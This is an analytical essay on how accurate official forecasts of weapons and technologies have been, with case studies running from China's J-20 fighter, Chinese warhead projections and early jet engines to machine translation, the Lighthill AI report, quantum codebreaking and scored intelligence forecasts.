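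That November, the deputy commander of China's air force, General He Weirong, gave a different date. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff study for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that he expected a new fighter to fly soon and to enter service between 2017 and 2019. Forecasters had expected prototype testing to start in 2012, but the fighter, the J-20, made its first public flight on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing.

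Gates conceded that China might be "somewhat further ahead" than American intelligence had indicated. But he defended his speech, saying he had meant that there would still be a large gap between the two countries' aircraft numbers in 2020. His new estimate was about 50 Chinese aircraft by 2020 and a couple of hundred by 2025.

China's defence ministry announced in September 2017 that the J-20 was in service. China does not publish the fleet's size. Outside estimates mostly range from about two dozen to about 50 aircraft for the end of 2020, and from a little over 200 to about 300 for 2025.

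| What Gates forecast | When he said it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese fifth-generation fighters by 2020 | July 2009 | Wrong: in service from 2017, with dozens by 2020 |
| Only a handful by 2025 | July 2009 | Wrong: at least 200 |
| A large American lead in 2020 | 2011, as what he had meant | Right |
| About 50 by 2020 and a couple of hundred by 2025 | 2011 | About right, though perhaps high for 2020 and low for 2025 |

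Gates's 2011 explanation does not make his 2009 forecast correct. He had forecast that China would have no fifth-generation aircraft, and he changed this to "many fewer than ours" only after the J-20 had flown. Gates himself counted the early J-20s as fifth-generation aircraft in his revised figures, which weakens the defense that they were not truly comparable to an F-22 because experts doubted their engines and stealth.

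The weaker claim still supported much of his case for ending F-22 production. The United States had several hundred fifth-generation fighters in 2020, well short of the 1,100 he had projected but many times the Chinese number. The forecast for 2025 was a more serious mistake, because a fleet of 200 or more poses a different problem for American planners than a handful would.

Better forecasts were available. In 1997 the Office of Naval Intelligence expected the fighter to enter service by 2015, two years too early. In May 2010, before the first flight, Wayne Ulman of the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center forecast around 2018, one year too late. A retired Taiwanese colonel overestimated China's pace by much more, predicting in 2004 that the aircraft would be in service around 2010, seven years too early.

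Some people have suggested that China built the J-20 quickly because it stole American designs. There is good evidence of theft. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted in an American court that he had conspired with hackers in China to steal data on military aircraft between October 2008 and March 2014. Prosecutors named the F-22 and the F-35, another fifth-generation fighter, among the targets. A retired Croatian admiral said in 2011 that Chinese agents had collected pieces of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999.

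It is much less clear that the theft explains the J-20's progress. Chang and Dotson cite Chinese media reports that engineers had finished defining the design by 2005, three years before the conspiracy that Su admitted to. Stolen data could still have helped with electronics, materials or later changes to the aircraft. The F-117 wreckage arrived early enough to help, but it came from a much older aircraft with a very different shape. Earlier thefts that never became public might also have contributed. On the public evidence, espionage probably helped somewhat, but the first flight came only about a year before forecasters expected it, so there is little forecasting error for espionage to explain.

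### Three other surprises

Chang and Dotson also examined three other Chinese weapons that had caused surprise, and found no single pattern.

The clearest miss was the Yuan-class submarine. In 2003 the Pentagon listed the types of attack submarine it expected China to have in 2010, and the Yuan was not among them. A photograph of a finished Yuan appeared on the Chinese internet in July 2004. American analysts later concluded that the class might have an engine system that lets a diesel submarine stay underwater for weeks.

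The Pentagon forecast China's anti-satellite missile well. In 2003 it projected that China would field such a weapon between 2005 and 2010, and in 2004 it projected that testing would begin soon. China used one to destroy its own weather satellite in January 2007. American officials had expected the weapon, though the precise date may have surprised them.

The third weapon was the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers. A 2009 estimate put its initial operational capability, the point at which a force can first use a weapon, in 2012. In August 2010 private analysts thought that point was "a ways off". That December the American commander in the Pacific announced that China had reached it. Whether these forecasts were too late depends on what counts as operational. China had not tested the missile against a moving ship at sea, and in July 2011 the chief of China's general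 staff said it was still in development.

Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US Navy intelligence, said in January 2011 that the Americans had been "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready. He also said they had been right about a great deal and had underestimated "a handful of things". The four cases don't show how common the error was, because Chang and Dotson chose weapons that people had already described as surprises.

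Their study gives several reasons for these surprises. The most convincing is that China's arms industry had changed. It had made little progress in the 1980s and early 1990s, and many analysts expected that to continue. As late as 2001 an American news magazine described China's industrial base as "decrepit". But the government had reformed the arms industry in the late 1990s, and Chinese firms were learning modern methods by making civilian goods for export. Shipbuilding and electronics improved most. Chang and Dotson acknowledge that predicting more of the same is usually right, which makes such a change easy to miss.

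Analysts also underestimated how threatened China's leaders felt. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during a crisis, and China's armed forces had no good way to stop them. Chinese engineers are thought to have begun preliminary research on the carrier-killing missile soon afterwards. Analysts who considered what China would want after that humiliation might have predicted the missile, though not when it would arrive.

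Secrecy explains only part of the surprise. China hid the Yuan submarine well, and American observers struggled to understand who in Beijing made military decisions. But Chinese journals had openly discussed new submarine engines, and the Pentagon's report for 2002 contained hints of them. The United States had too few analysts with security clearances who could read Chinese, and it was concentrating on the Middle East.

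China also spent heavily on research and obtained foreign technology through purchases, joint ventures and espionage. A forecast based only on the industry's own past performance would have left much of this out.

### Counting China's warheads

The Pentagon reports to Congress on China's forces every year, so readers can compare its projections of Chinese nuclear warheads with its later counts.

| Pentagon report | Warheads China had | Projection |
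|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | No new count used here | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 projection was much too low if it meant that the stockpile would roughly double. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* put the implied total at fewer than 500 warheads after ten years. China passed 500 in three years, as Defense Daily's *China’s Nuclear Warhead Buildup Exceeding Previous Projections, New DoD Report Says* reported in 2023. Read literally, "at least double" sets only a minimum, so the Pentagon was right, but a planner would have learned very little from it about how large the force might become.

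The Pentagon raised its projections in 2021, the year outside researchers used satellite images to reveal three new fields in China with room for up to 320 missile silos. As with Soviet ICBMs, photographs of construction improved the forecasts, but they could not show how many silos China would fill or how many warheads each missile would carry.

In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we’ve made". Schneider (2026) uses this remark in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* to criticise the Pentagon's record. The remark is true of the 2020 projection, but not of older ones. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected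 more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported that year. American forecasts of China's arsenal therefore went from too high to too low, as forecasts of Soviet ICBMs had.

The forecasts may now be too high again. The Pentagon's newest report, released in December 2025, found that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because China was producing warheads more slowly than before (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). The Pentagon still considers China on track for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it has not repeated its 2022 projection of 1,500 by 2035.

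China added about 400 warheads between 2019 and mid-2024, or roughly 80 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024). To go from about 610 at the end of 2024 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add 65 a year, or 78 if "by 2030" means the start of that year. Either rate is possible, but production would have to recover from the slowdown.

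Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth from 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. They consider the projection feasible but dependent on many unknowns, including the supply of plutonium. China probably has enough for about 1,000 warheads and would need to make more to go far beyond that.

The later counts of Chinese warheads are also less certain than the final tallies of Soviet missiles, because outsiders can photograph silos but not stored warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620 warheads, but they can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning as many as 160 to the new silos. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of these silos, but Korda's team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this.

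As in the Soviet case, the most important unknown may be how many weapons the other side wants. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized their force according to who they think their main adversary is. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and came to regard it as sufficient. If he is right, the present build-up will slow when they decide they have enough to deter a new adversary, and forecasters cannot predict when that will be by extrapolating recent growth.

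## Mistaking the limits of a method for the limits of a technology

Analysts of China's arsenal have to guess what a rival's leaders want, but governments also ask expert committees whether engineers anywhere can build something, and how soon. The experts usually work out how far the best method they know can go. Their calculation can be right and the forecast still wrong, because somebody may use another method or settle for an easier version of the goal.

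### Turbines for aircraft

In a gas turbine, burning fuel heats compressed air, and the hot gas spins a wheel. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied gas turbines for the Navy. Its members included Theodore von Kármán, one of the world's leading aerodynamicists. The committee was fairly hopeful about turbines for ships, its main subject, but in its report of 10 June it wrote that the gas turbine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes".

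The committee's reason was weight. Aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower, and the committee thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15. Getting near 1.1 seemed to them "beyond the realm of possibility with existing materials".

The German Heinkel He 178, a jet aircraft, had already flown on 27 August 1939. In Britain, Frank Whittle had run a jet engine on a test bench in 1937, and the Gloster company was building an aircraft for a later version of the engine. That aircraft flew in May 1941. Both programmes were secret, so the committee can't be blamed for leaving them out.

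The committee's weight figure fits the turbines industry was then building for power stations and factories, which had to run for years and didn't need to be light. Those machines also delivered their power through a turning shaft. A jet engine takes only enough power from the turbine to drive its own compressor and gets its thrust from the exhaust. M. L. Bramson, a widely respected consulting engineer according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, studied Whittle's proposals in the 1930s. He had distrusted all such turbines because every practical attempt had failed. He changed his mind after two weeks because Whittle had found a use that needed the energy in the exhaust instead of the shaft.

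Germany's wartime Jumo 004 jet engine shows that the figure was far too high. The engine weighed about 1,600 pounds and gave about 2,000 pounds of thrust. At 375 miles per hour, one pound of thrust delivers one horsepower, so the engine weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. Thrust falls somewhat in flight, but even with a generous allowance for that, the committee's minimum was more than ten times too high.

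The 1940 committee limited its judgment on gas turbines for aircraft to existing materials and to the temperatures expected in "the immediate future", though it gave no date. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) overstates this judgment by repeating the popular story that "experts" said gas turbines would never power aircraft. Lockheed and Northrop still designed turbines of their own, but the first jet engine the United States got was General Electric's version of Whittle's British design. An American jet flew with it in October 1942, a little over two years after the committee reported.

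### Rockets between continents

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, was advising the Senate on atomic energy in late 1945. According to a press caption held by the Truman Library, *Dr. Vannevar Bush speaking to the Senate Atomic Committee*, he warned against outlawing the bomb before a strong international control agency existed. On 3 December he also told the senators that a 3,000-mile "high-angle rocket" was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years", and that he wished the public would leave it out of their thinking.

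Bush was talking about a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb and be "a precise weapon", able to hit a chosen city. People who quote him often omit this specification. The best rocket of the time, the German V-2, carried about a tonne for 200 miles and often missed by several miles. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tonnes. Bush's rocket therefore needed fifteen times the V-2's range, over four times its load and much better aim.

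The hydrogen bomb made an ICBM easier to build, because it could destroy a city even if it exploded miles away, and designers soon expected to make it light. In 1954 an Air Force panel under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement for America's planned ICBM from 1,500 feet to two or three miles. Bush had treated the weight and power of the 1945 bomb as fixed, so he assumed that any improvement had to come from the rocket.

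The Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 came less than twelve years after Bush spoke. He was right about "today", and twelve years arguably counts as "many". But a missile like this takes years to develop, so a government that leaves it out of its thinking until it is nearly possible will start late. In July 1947 the Army Air Forces cancelled their long-range rocket project, MX-774, mainly because their budget was shrinking. Many other officials shared Bush's doubts, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced the decision.

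### Translation by computer

Machine translation seemed to start well in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating selected Russian sentences into readable English. About ten years and $20 million later, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on what to fund, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, appeared in 1966.

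The committee defined machine translation strictly, as turning foreign text into useful English text without any human translating or editing. It found that nobody had done this for general scientific writing and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. It considered a sudden breakthrough possible but "very unlikely" and, like the turbine committee, gave no date.

The committee had good evidence. After eight years of work, Georgetown's researchers still needed people to correct the output, which made it slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. A system based on theirs translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In a reading test, people read raw machine translations of physics papers 21 percent more slowly than others read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also noticed that the 1954 samples read better than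 those of the 1960s. The early demonstration had used simple, selected sentences, so it was weak evidence of how well a machine could translate ordinary text.

The committee then compared costs using figures from the Air Force's translation centre and the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that hired freelance translators.

| How the government got its translation | Cost per 1,000 words |
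|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) |
| Air Force machine, with human editing | $36 (Russian words) |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) |

The last row counts words in a different language from the others, but the research service would still be cheaper than the machine unless 1,000 Russian words translated into more than 2,250 English words. The comparison also understates the machine's cost, because the $36 leaves out overhead and equipment.

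Editing made up 31 percent of the machine's cost, so even a program whose output needed no editing would have cost about $25, less than the contractors but probably more than the research service. The largest expense, at 40 percent, was assembling the finished pages with their figures and equations.

The committee also saw little need for more translation. The research service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee mocked the idea of meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", but admitted it might have felt differently if the need had been pressing.

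This is the weakest part of the analysis. The committee measured demand by how much translation people requested when humans had to do the work. It did not consider the much larger number of readers who would never pay a translator but would use a rough translation that cost almost nothing.

The committee printed a more hopeful view from Victor Yngve, a machine translation researcher at MIT. He agreed that the existing systems were useless without editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, and he expected faster computers to make it economical. He thought a machine would first have to "understand" its text, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would know how to do that.

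ALPAC recommended two kinds of spending, though it is often remembered as the committee that told the government to stop spending. The first was research on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it said the government should judge as science and not by its use to translators. The second was practical work to make translation faster, cheaper and better, including tools for human translators. In a German military trial, translators without a computer-made glossary of a text's technical terms took on average 66 percent longer than those who had one.

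Some of the academy's reviewers worried that officials would miss this. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired its science policy committee, forwarded a further statement from Pierce asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Pierce wanted four or five large centres to do the work, because small experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and the real problems appeared only with big grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

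### How long ALPAC was right

The committee's judgment about the immediate future was correct. The Air Force adopted a better system, Systran, in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary. In the late 1990s, free websites began offering the public translations of general text that ordinary readers found useful, though often clumsy. Fluent translation came after 2016. By the committee's strict definition, its forecast remained correct for thirty to fifty years, depending on how good a translation must be to count as "useful".

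The method that overturned it did not rely on linguists writing rules. Around 1990, IBM researchers gave a computer a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is how likely the sentence is as English, and the second is how likely a translator is to produce *f* from it. The program estimated both from counts in the texts. Later systems replaced the counting with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values, which are set by training on examples.

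ALPAC had come close to this idea without recognising it. Its members admired a system in Luxembourg that searched earlier documents for the sentence most like the one a translator was working on, and that improved as people added to it. But they saw it as an aid for translators, and based their forecast about full automation on the grammar-based programs they had tested.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

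In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey artificial intelligence. He was not an AI researcher, and he spent two months on the survey. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He included in the bridge any program that imitated human abilities without being useful or explaining the brain, such as one that played chess. He thought the first two areas had made respectable if disappointing progress. He wrote that work on the bridge had mostly failed and that a general-purpose problem-solving program seemed "as remote as ever".

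His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has to consider bᵈ possibilities. In chess *b* is around 30, so looking six moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time, since 30² is 900. Faster computers alone therefore seemed unable to solve the problem.

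Programs could cut down the search with heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look. Lighthill accepted this but pointed out that people had to supply the rules. He wrote that the best chess programs played about as well as a good English county club player, and that most of their skill came from the humans who had told them how to evaluate a position. He concluded that programs would succeed in narrow subjects where people had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge.

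That led to his forecast. He reported that people who had studied this work had generally concluded that it was "unrealistic to expect" general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century. He refused to speculate beyond 2000.

Two of the four replies largely supported Lighthill. One was from Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist. The other was from Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh, who praised the critique of AI as technology but thought the field valuable for making theories of the mind precise enough to test. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that Lighthill's "bridge" was really basic research into how intelligent behaviour is possible, and that the other two areas took most of their ideas from it. He also thought nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go in dealing with the combinatorial explosion. Donald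 Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's AI group, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans.

McCarthy, one of those Americans, answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He was right. One technique on Michie's list, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that cannot change the result. At its best, it reduces the 729 million lines of play to about 54,000. But McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had published predictions that failed, and he himself lost a £250 bet on better chess programs by 1978.

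| Lighthill's judgment in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No general learning system with a large body of knowledge in the 20th century | Right |
| Recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong: neural networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s |
| Poor prospects for machine translation versatile enough to sell | Wrong, though for general text it took over 20 years |
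| The field of AI would split into separate specialities within 25 years | Largely right, until neural networks brought many of them together again |

Lighthill's main forecast was much more accurate than those of some of the scientists who wrote to him. They had suggested that a general intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

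Lighthill's date has held up better than his reasoning. Computers reached the top level in chess first, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using fast search and an evaluation function built largely by people. Lighthill had described that method correctly but underestimated how far it could go. More importantly, he assumed that human experts had to supply a program's knowledge. He thought machine learning was feasible only for tiny problems, such as recognising the spoken digits.

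Neural networks avoid this because training adjusts their values in small steps instead of searching through every combination. For each batch of examples, the computer works out which small change to each value would reduce the error, and makes all the changes together. The work for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of values, not exponentially. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself, with no human advice beyond the rules. The large language models of the 2020s then did for general knowledge what Lighthill had thought could not realistically be done before 2000.

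### Did the forecasts make themselves true?

A committee that advises a funding body can help make its own negative forecast come true. If funding stops and progress then stops, the forecast looks accurate whether or not the reasoning was sound. Lighthill recognized part of this problem, noting that he was writing for a body whose decisions could strongly influence the future of British AI. He also predicted that if the bridge research kept failing, it would lose its prestige and then its funding. He deserves little credit for that forecast because his own survey helped bring about the outcome.

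British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next big programme began only after a review meeting in September 1982. But Lighthill's survey may not have been the original cause. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council gave Lighthill an early steer on a report that was supposed to be independent. The council was apparently worried about money. Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions concerns about the cost. Sutherland, who defended the field, thought much British work was already seven years behind the main American laboratories.

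The United States provides a rough comparison. Michie put the American AI effort at no less than twenty times Britain's. American agencies also cut some AI funding in the 1970s, but they kept funding large laboratories, which did not produce a general learning system by 2000 either. Lighthill's report is therefore unlikely to have delayed the whole field by much.

Britain itself probably lost more. Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the main developers of neural networks, earned his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and then moved to America after struggling to find funding in Britain. By 1982, however, Lighthill was claiming that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", although Michie, his chief opponent there, had moved "to the sidelines".

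ALPAC's effect is harder to measure. Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions with machine translation projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, points out that work also continued at Wayne State University and that the report's impact is sometimes exaggerated. But the committee's distinction between translation and linguistics was hard to apply. According to Hutchins (1996), most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full machine translation, so cutting funding for translation largely meant cutting it for linguistics too.

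The funding cuts plausibly delayed good machine translation by a few years, but they do not explain most of the wait. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested a similar statistical approach in 1949. The IBM researchers who revived the idea explained that they now had much faster computers and large collections of text in electronic form. Translation grants in 1966 could have bought neither on the necessary scale. They could have paid for people to collect texts and try statistical methods on small problems, which might have saved some years once the computers were ready.

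### Quantum computers and encryption

The most recent of these judgments, on quantum computing, has not yet proved right or wrong. Much of the internet's security has relied on RSA, a form of encryption that is safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers. A quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could factor them quickly if it were big and reliable enough. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for a study of the prospects for such a machine, according to the National Academies.

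The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) called it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA encryption that uses a 617-digit number, "within the next decade". The report was released in December 2018, so the decade ends in December 2028, or during 2029 if it starts at formal publication. "Highly unexpected" is not on the intelligence agencies' official scale of probability terms. The nearest term is "highly improbable", which means 5 to 20 percent.

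The committee based its judgment on the current state of the field and "recent rates of progress". Engineers can make progress by building larger machines, and theorists can make progress by finding ways to do the same job with smaller ones. Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are error-prone, so a machine has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

In 2012 researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. In 2019, a few months after the committee reported, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology found a way to do it with 20 million. Inside Quantum Technology's *New Study Shows How Quantum Computer Could Break 2048-bit RSA Encryption* puts the running time at eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the requirement to fewer than one million qubits running for less than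 a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that uses more efficient error correction to bring the number below 100,000.

Part of this reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. But engineers find size the hardest part, so needing fewer qubits brings forward the date when such a machine could be built. Anyone who had projected the machines' growth towards a fixed target of a billion qubits would have predicted a date much too late.

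Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, and quantum computers are still well short of that. IBM announced a chip with 1,121 physical qubits in December 2023, and it plans a computer with 200 logical qubits in 2029. The forecast will therefore probably hold, unless theorists find another large saving or somebody is far ahead of the published plans.

This committee handled its own forecast better than most. OODA Loop's *Quantum computing that can crack modern encryption more than a decade away* quotes its argument that new encryption was urgent even if the machine was more than ten years off, because the danger was so great and the changeover would be long and uncertain. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. If messages must stay secret for 15 years and replacing the encryption takes 10, the last message sent under the old encryption must stay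 secret until 25 years from now, so ruling out the machine for ten years is not nearly enough.

The US government published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024 and aims to finish most of the changeover by 2035. The warning may also affect whether the forecast comes true, because a codebreaking machine is less useful to its builder once important secrets have moved to new encryption. The result could also be hard to check, because a government that builds such a machine will have strong reasons to hide it. If the forecast appears correct in 2028, that will mean only that nobody has shown such a machine in public.

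## How often official forecasts are right, and the errors in the other direction

A correct negative forecast is easy to forget because no event reminds anyone of it. Few people will look up the National Academies' forecast to credit the committee if nobody has broken RSA-2048 by the end of 2028, but writers will quote it for decades if somebody has.

A collection of failures therefore cannot give a failure rate. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 negative forecasts, 5 percent of them fail, and historians write about 90 percent of the failures but only 1 percent of the successes. They will cover 45 failures and 9 or 10 successes, so about 83 percent of the forecasts they cover will be failures. For a much worse agency, whose forecasts fail 20 percent of the time, the figure would be about 96 percent, so someone who knew only the histories could hardly tell the two agencies apart.

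Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing for Good Authority, points out that legislative inquiries and news investigations have the same bias, since they expose failures rather than showing how competent agencies normally are. Agencies could correct this impression by tracking their own accuracy, but most do not, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

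A few studies have scored whole sets of forecasts. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) scored American judgments about which countries would seek nuclear weapons. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored published predictions about weapons and military equipment.

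| Study | Forecasts | Official? | Horizon | Who judged the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 199 judgments in NIEs from 1957 to 1966 | Yes | Usually ten years | Miller, using other scholars' data on which countries sought the bomb | 78% right |
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 forecasts from 2005 to 2011 | Yes | Nearly all under a year | Two experts from outside the unit | 94% right |
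| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from the 1990s | Mostly not | About 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | Average score of 76% |

In the first two studies, a forecast counted as right if its probability fell on the correct side of 50 percent. A "no" held with 60 percent confidence was therefore scored the same as one held with 99 percent.

### Who would seek the bomb

Miller's set is the closest match to the famous failures, because it consists of official judgments about a new weapon, made years in advance. But those judgments were about intentions, such as whether Sweden would want a bomb, which is a different question from how soon a country already building one would finish.

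According to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, the estimates contained 116 testable predictions that a country would not seek nuclear weapons, and 99 of them (85 percent) were right. Of the 36 events that the drafters gave no chance at all, 3 happened. That record would be respectable if they had called those events very unlikely, but it is not good enough for events they had ruled out.

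The judgments are not all independent, since West Germany and Japan account for 20 each. Miller also left out 54 others that used words like "could" or "might" and so could not be wrong. The overall score falls to 75 percent with a different scholar's data on which countries sought the bomb.

The agencies were right less than half the time in 1957 and 1958, but 87 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early errors were false alarms. Of 32 early predictions that a country would seek the bomb, only 14 came true. The agencies had repeatedly and wrongly judged that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany wanted the bomb.

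For the countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets, the early forecasts had a Brier score of 0.52, worse than the no-skill baseline of 0.24. In the 1960s the agencies scored 0.065 on these countries, against a baseline of 0.23. Since the baseline had barely changed, the improvement came from greater skill and not just easier questions.

Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early mistakes, and he has good evidence against several other explanations. The improvement came before President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, the new spy satellites were mostly aimed at other countries, and the drafters' wording did not become vaguer. But the share of correct judgments rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and such a fast rise could have a cause that nobody recorded. Accuracy remained high, with 89 percent of the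 judgments in a 1974 estimate correct.

In a small audit of the reasoning behind the 1960s forecasts about West Germany and Japan, Miller also found that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons. But on West Germany they put too much weight on treaties, and in 1960 and 1961 they did not mention how strongly the United States would object.

### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

The Canadian forecasts came from 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, but they removed these numbers from the finished report. One analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

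The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, compared with a no-skill baseline of 0.24. The analysts were also underconfident, as they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The correction that best fitted the data turns a stated 10 percent into about 1 percent. Mandel and Barnes suggest a simpler version that replaces 10 percent with 0 and 25 percent with 10. This would have reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 13 percentage points to 5. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

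About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had worded them loosely. Counting these as partly right or unknown worsens the score only to 0.090.

A more serious worry is that the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96 percent of the forecasts ran for less than a year and that more than half got a nearly perfect score. The study's experts rated 55 percent of the questions as "harder", but they did so afterwards, when hindsight could have affected them, and it is unclear what the questions were harder than. Tetlock and Mellers also object to the scoring, which treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. An analyst whose only error was missing a world war would still get an excellent score.

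Mandel and Barnes (2017) partly answered this in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score. The analysts were again accurate and underconfident, and they did as well on the key judgments, which a report puts first, as on the rest. So trivial questions probably do not explain the result. But an important question can still be easy over six months, since a missile that will be ready next spring is usually already being tested. The Canadian record is therefore little evidence of how accurate forecasts are over ten or fifteen years.

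### Military technology twenty years ahead

Kott and Perconti looked for longer-term forecasts and found very few official ones. The 81 statements they used came from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, papers on an Army planning project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Only the Army project was in any sense official, and it contributed to at most 14 of the statements.

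The judges counted a technology as having arrived if any advanced country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Accuracy rises to 81 percent if every statement that was at least half right counts as correct, and to 89 percent if pointing to a promising line of research is enough. These alternatives are why Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, gave NATO a figure of "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

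Even the lower figure gives little reason to trust negative forecasts, because almost all the statements predicted that something would arrive. The study also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge is a profound limitation. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available", so the study cannot measure calibration.

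Only five of the statements were negative, all from the Brookings book by Michael O'Hanlon. One was that networks would not have the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield, but soldiers were watching live drone video well before 2020. Another was that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry a laser weapon. The same list included an opposing prediction by two other authors, that lasers on aircraft would be able to destroy enemy aircraft, so some of the list would be right whatever happened.

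Forecasts about information technologies (sensors, computing, communications and cyberattack) were more accurate, averaging 0.87, than those about physical technologies such as guns, armour and vehicles, which averaged 0.65. An earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80 percent right in computing and communications and less than half elsewhere. Its author attributed this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Physical technologies more often depend on solving a particular problem, such as how to power a laser on a truck.

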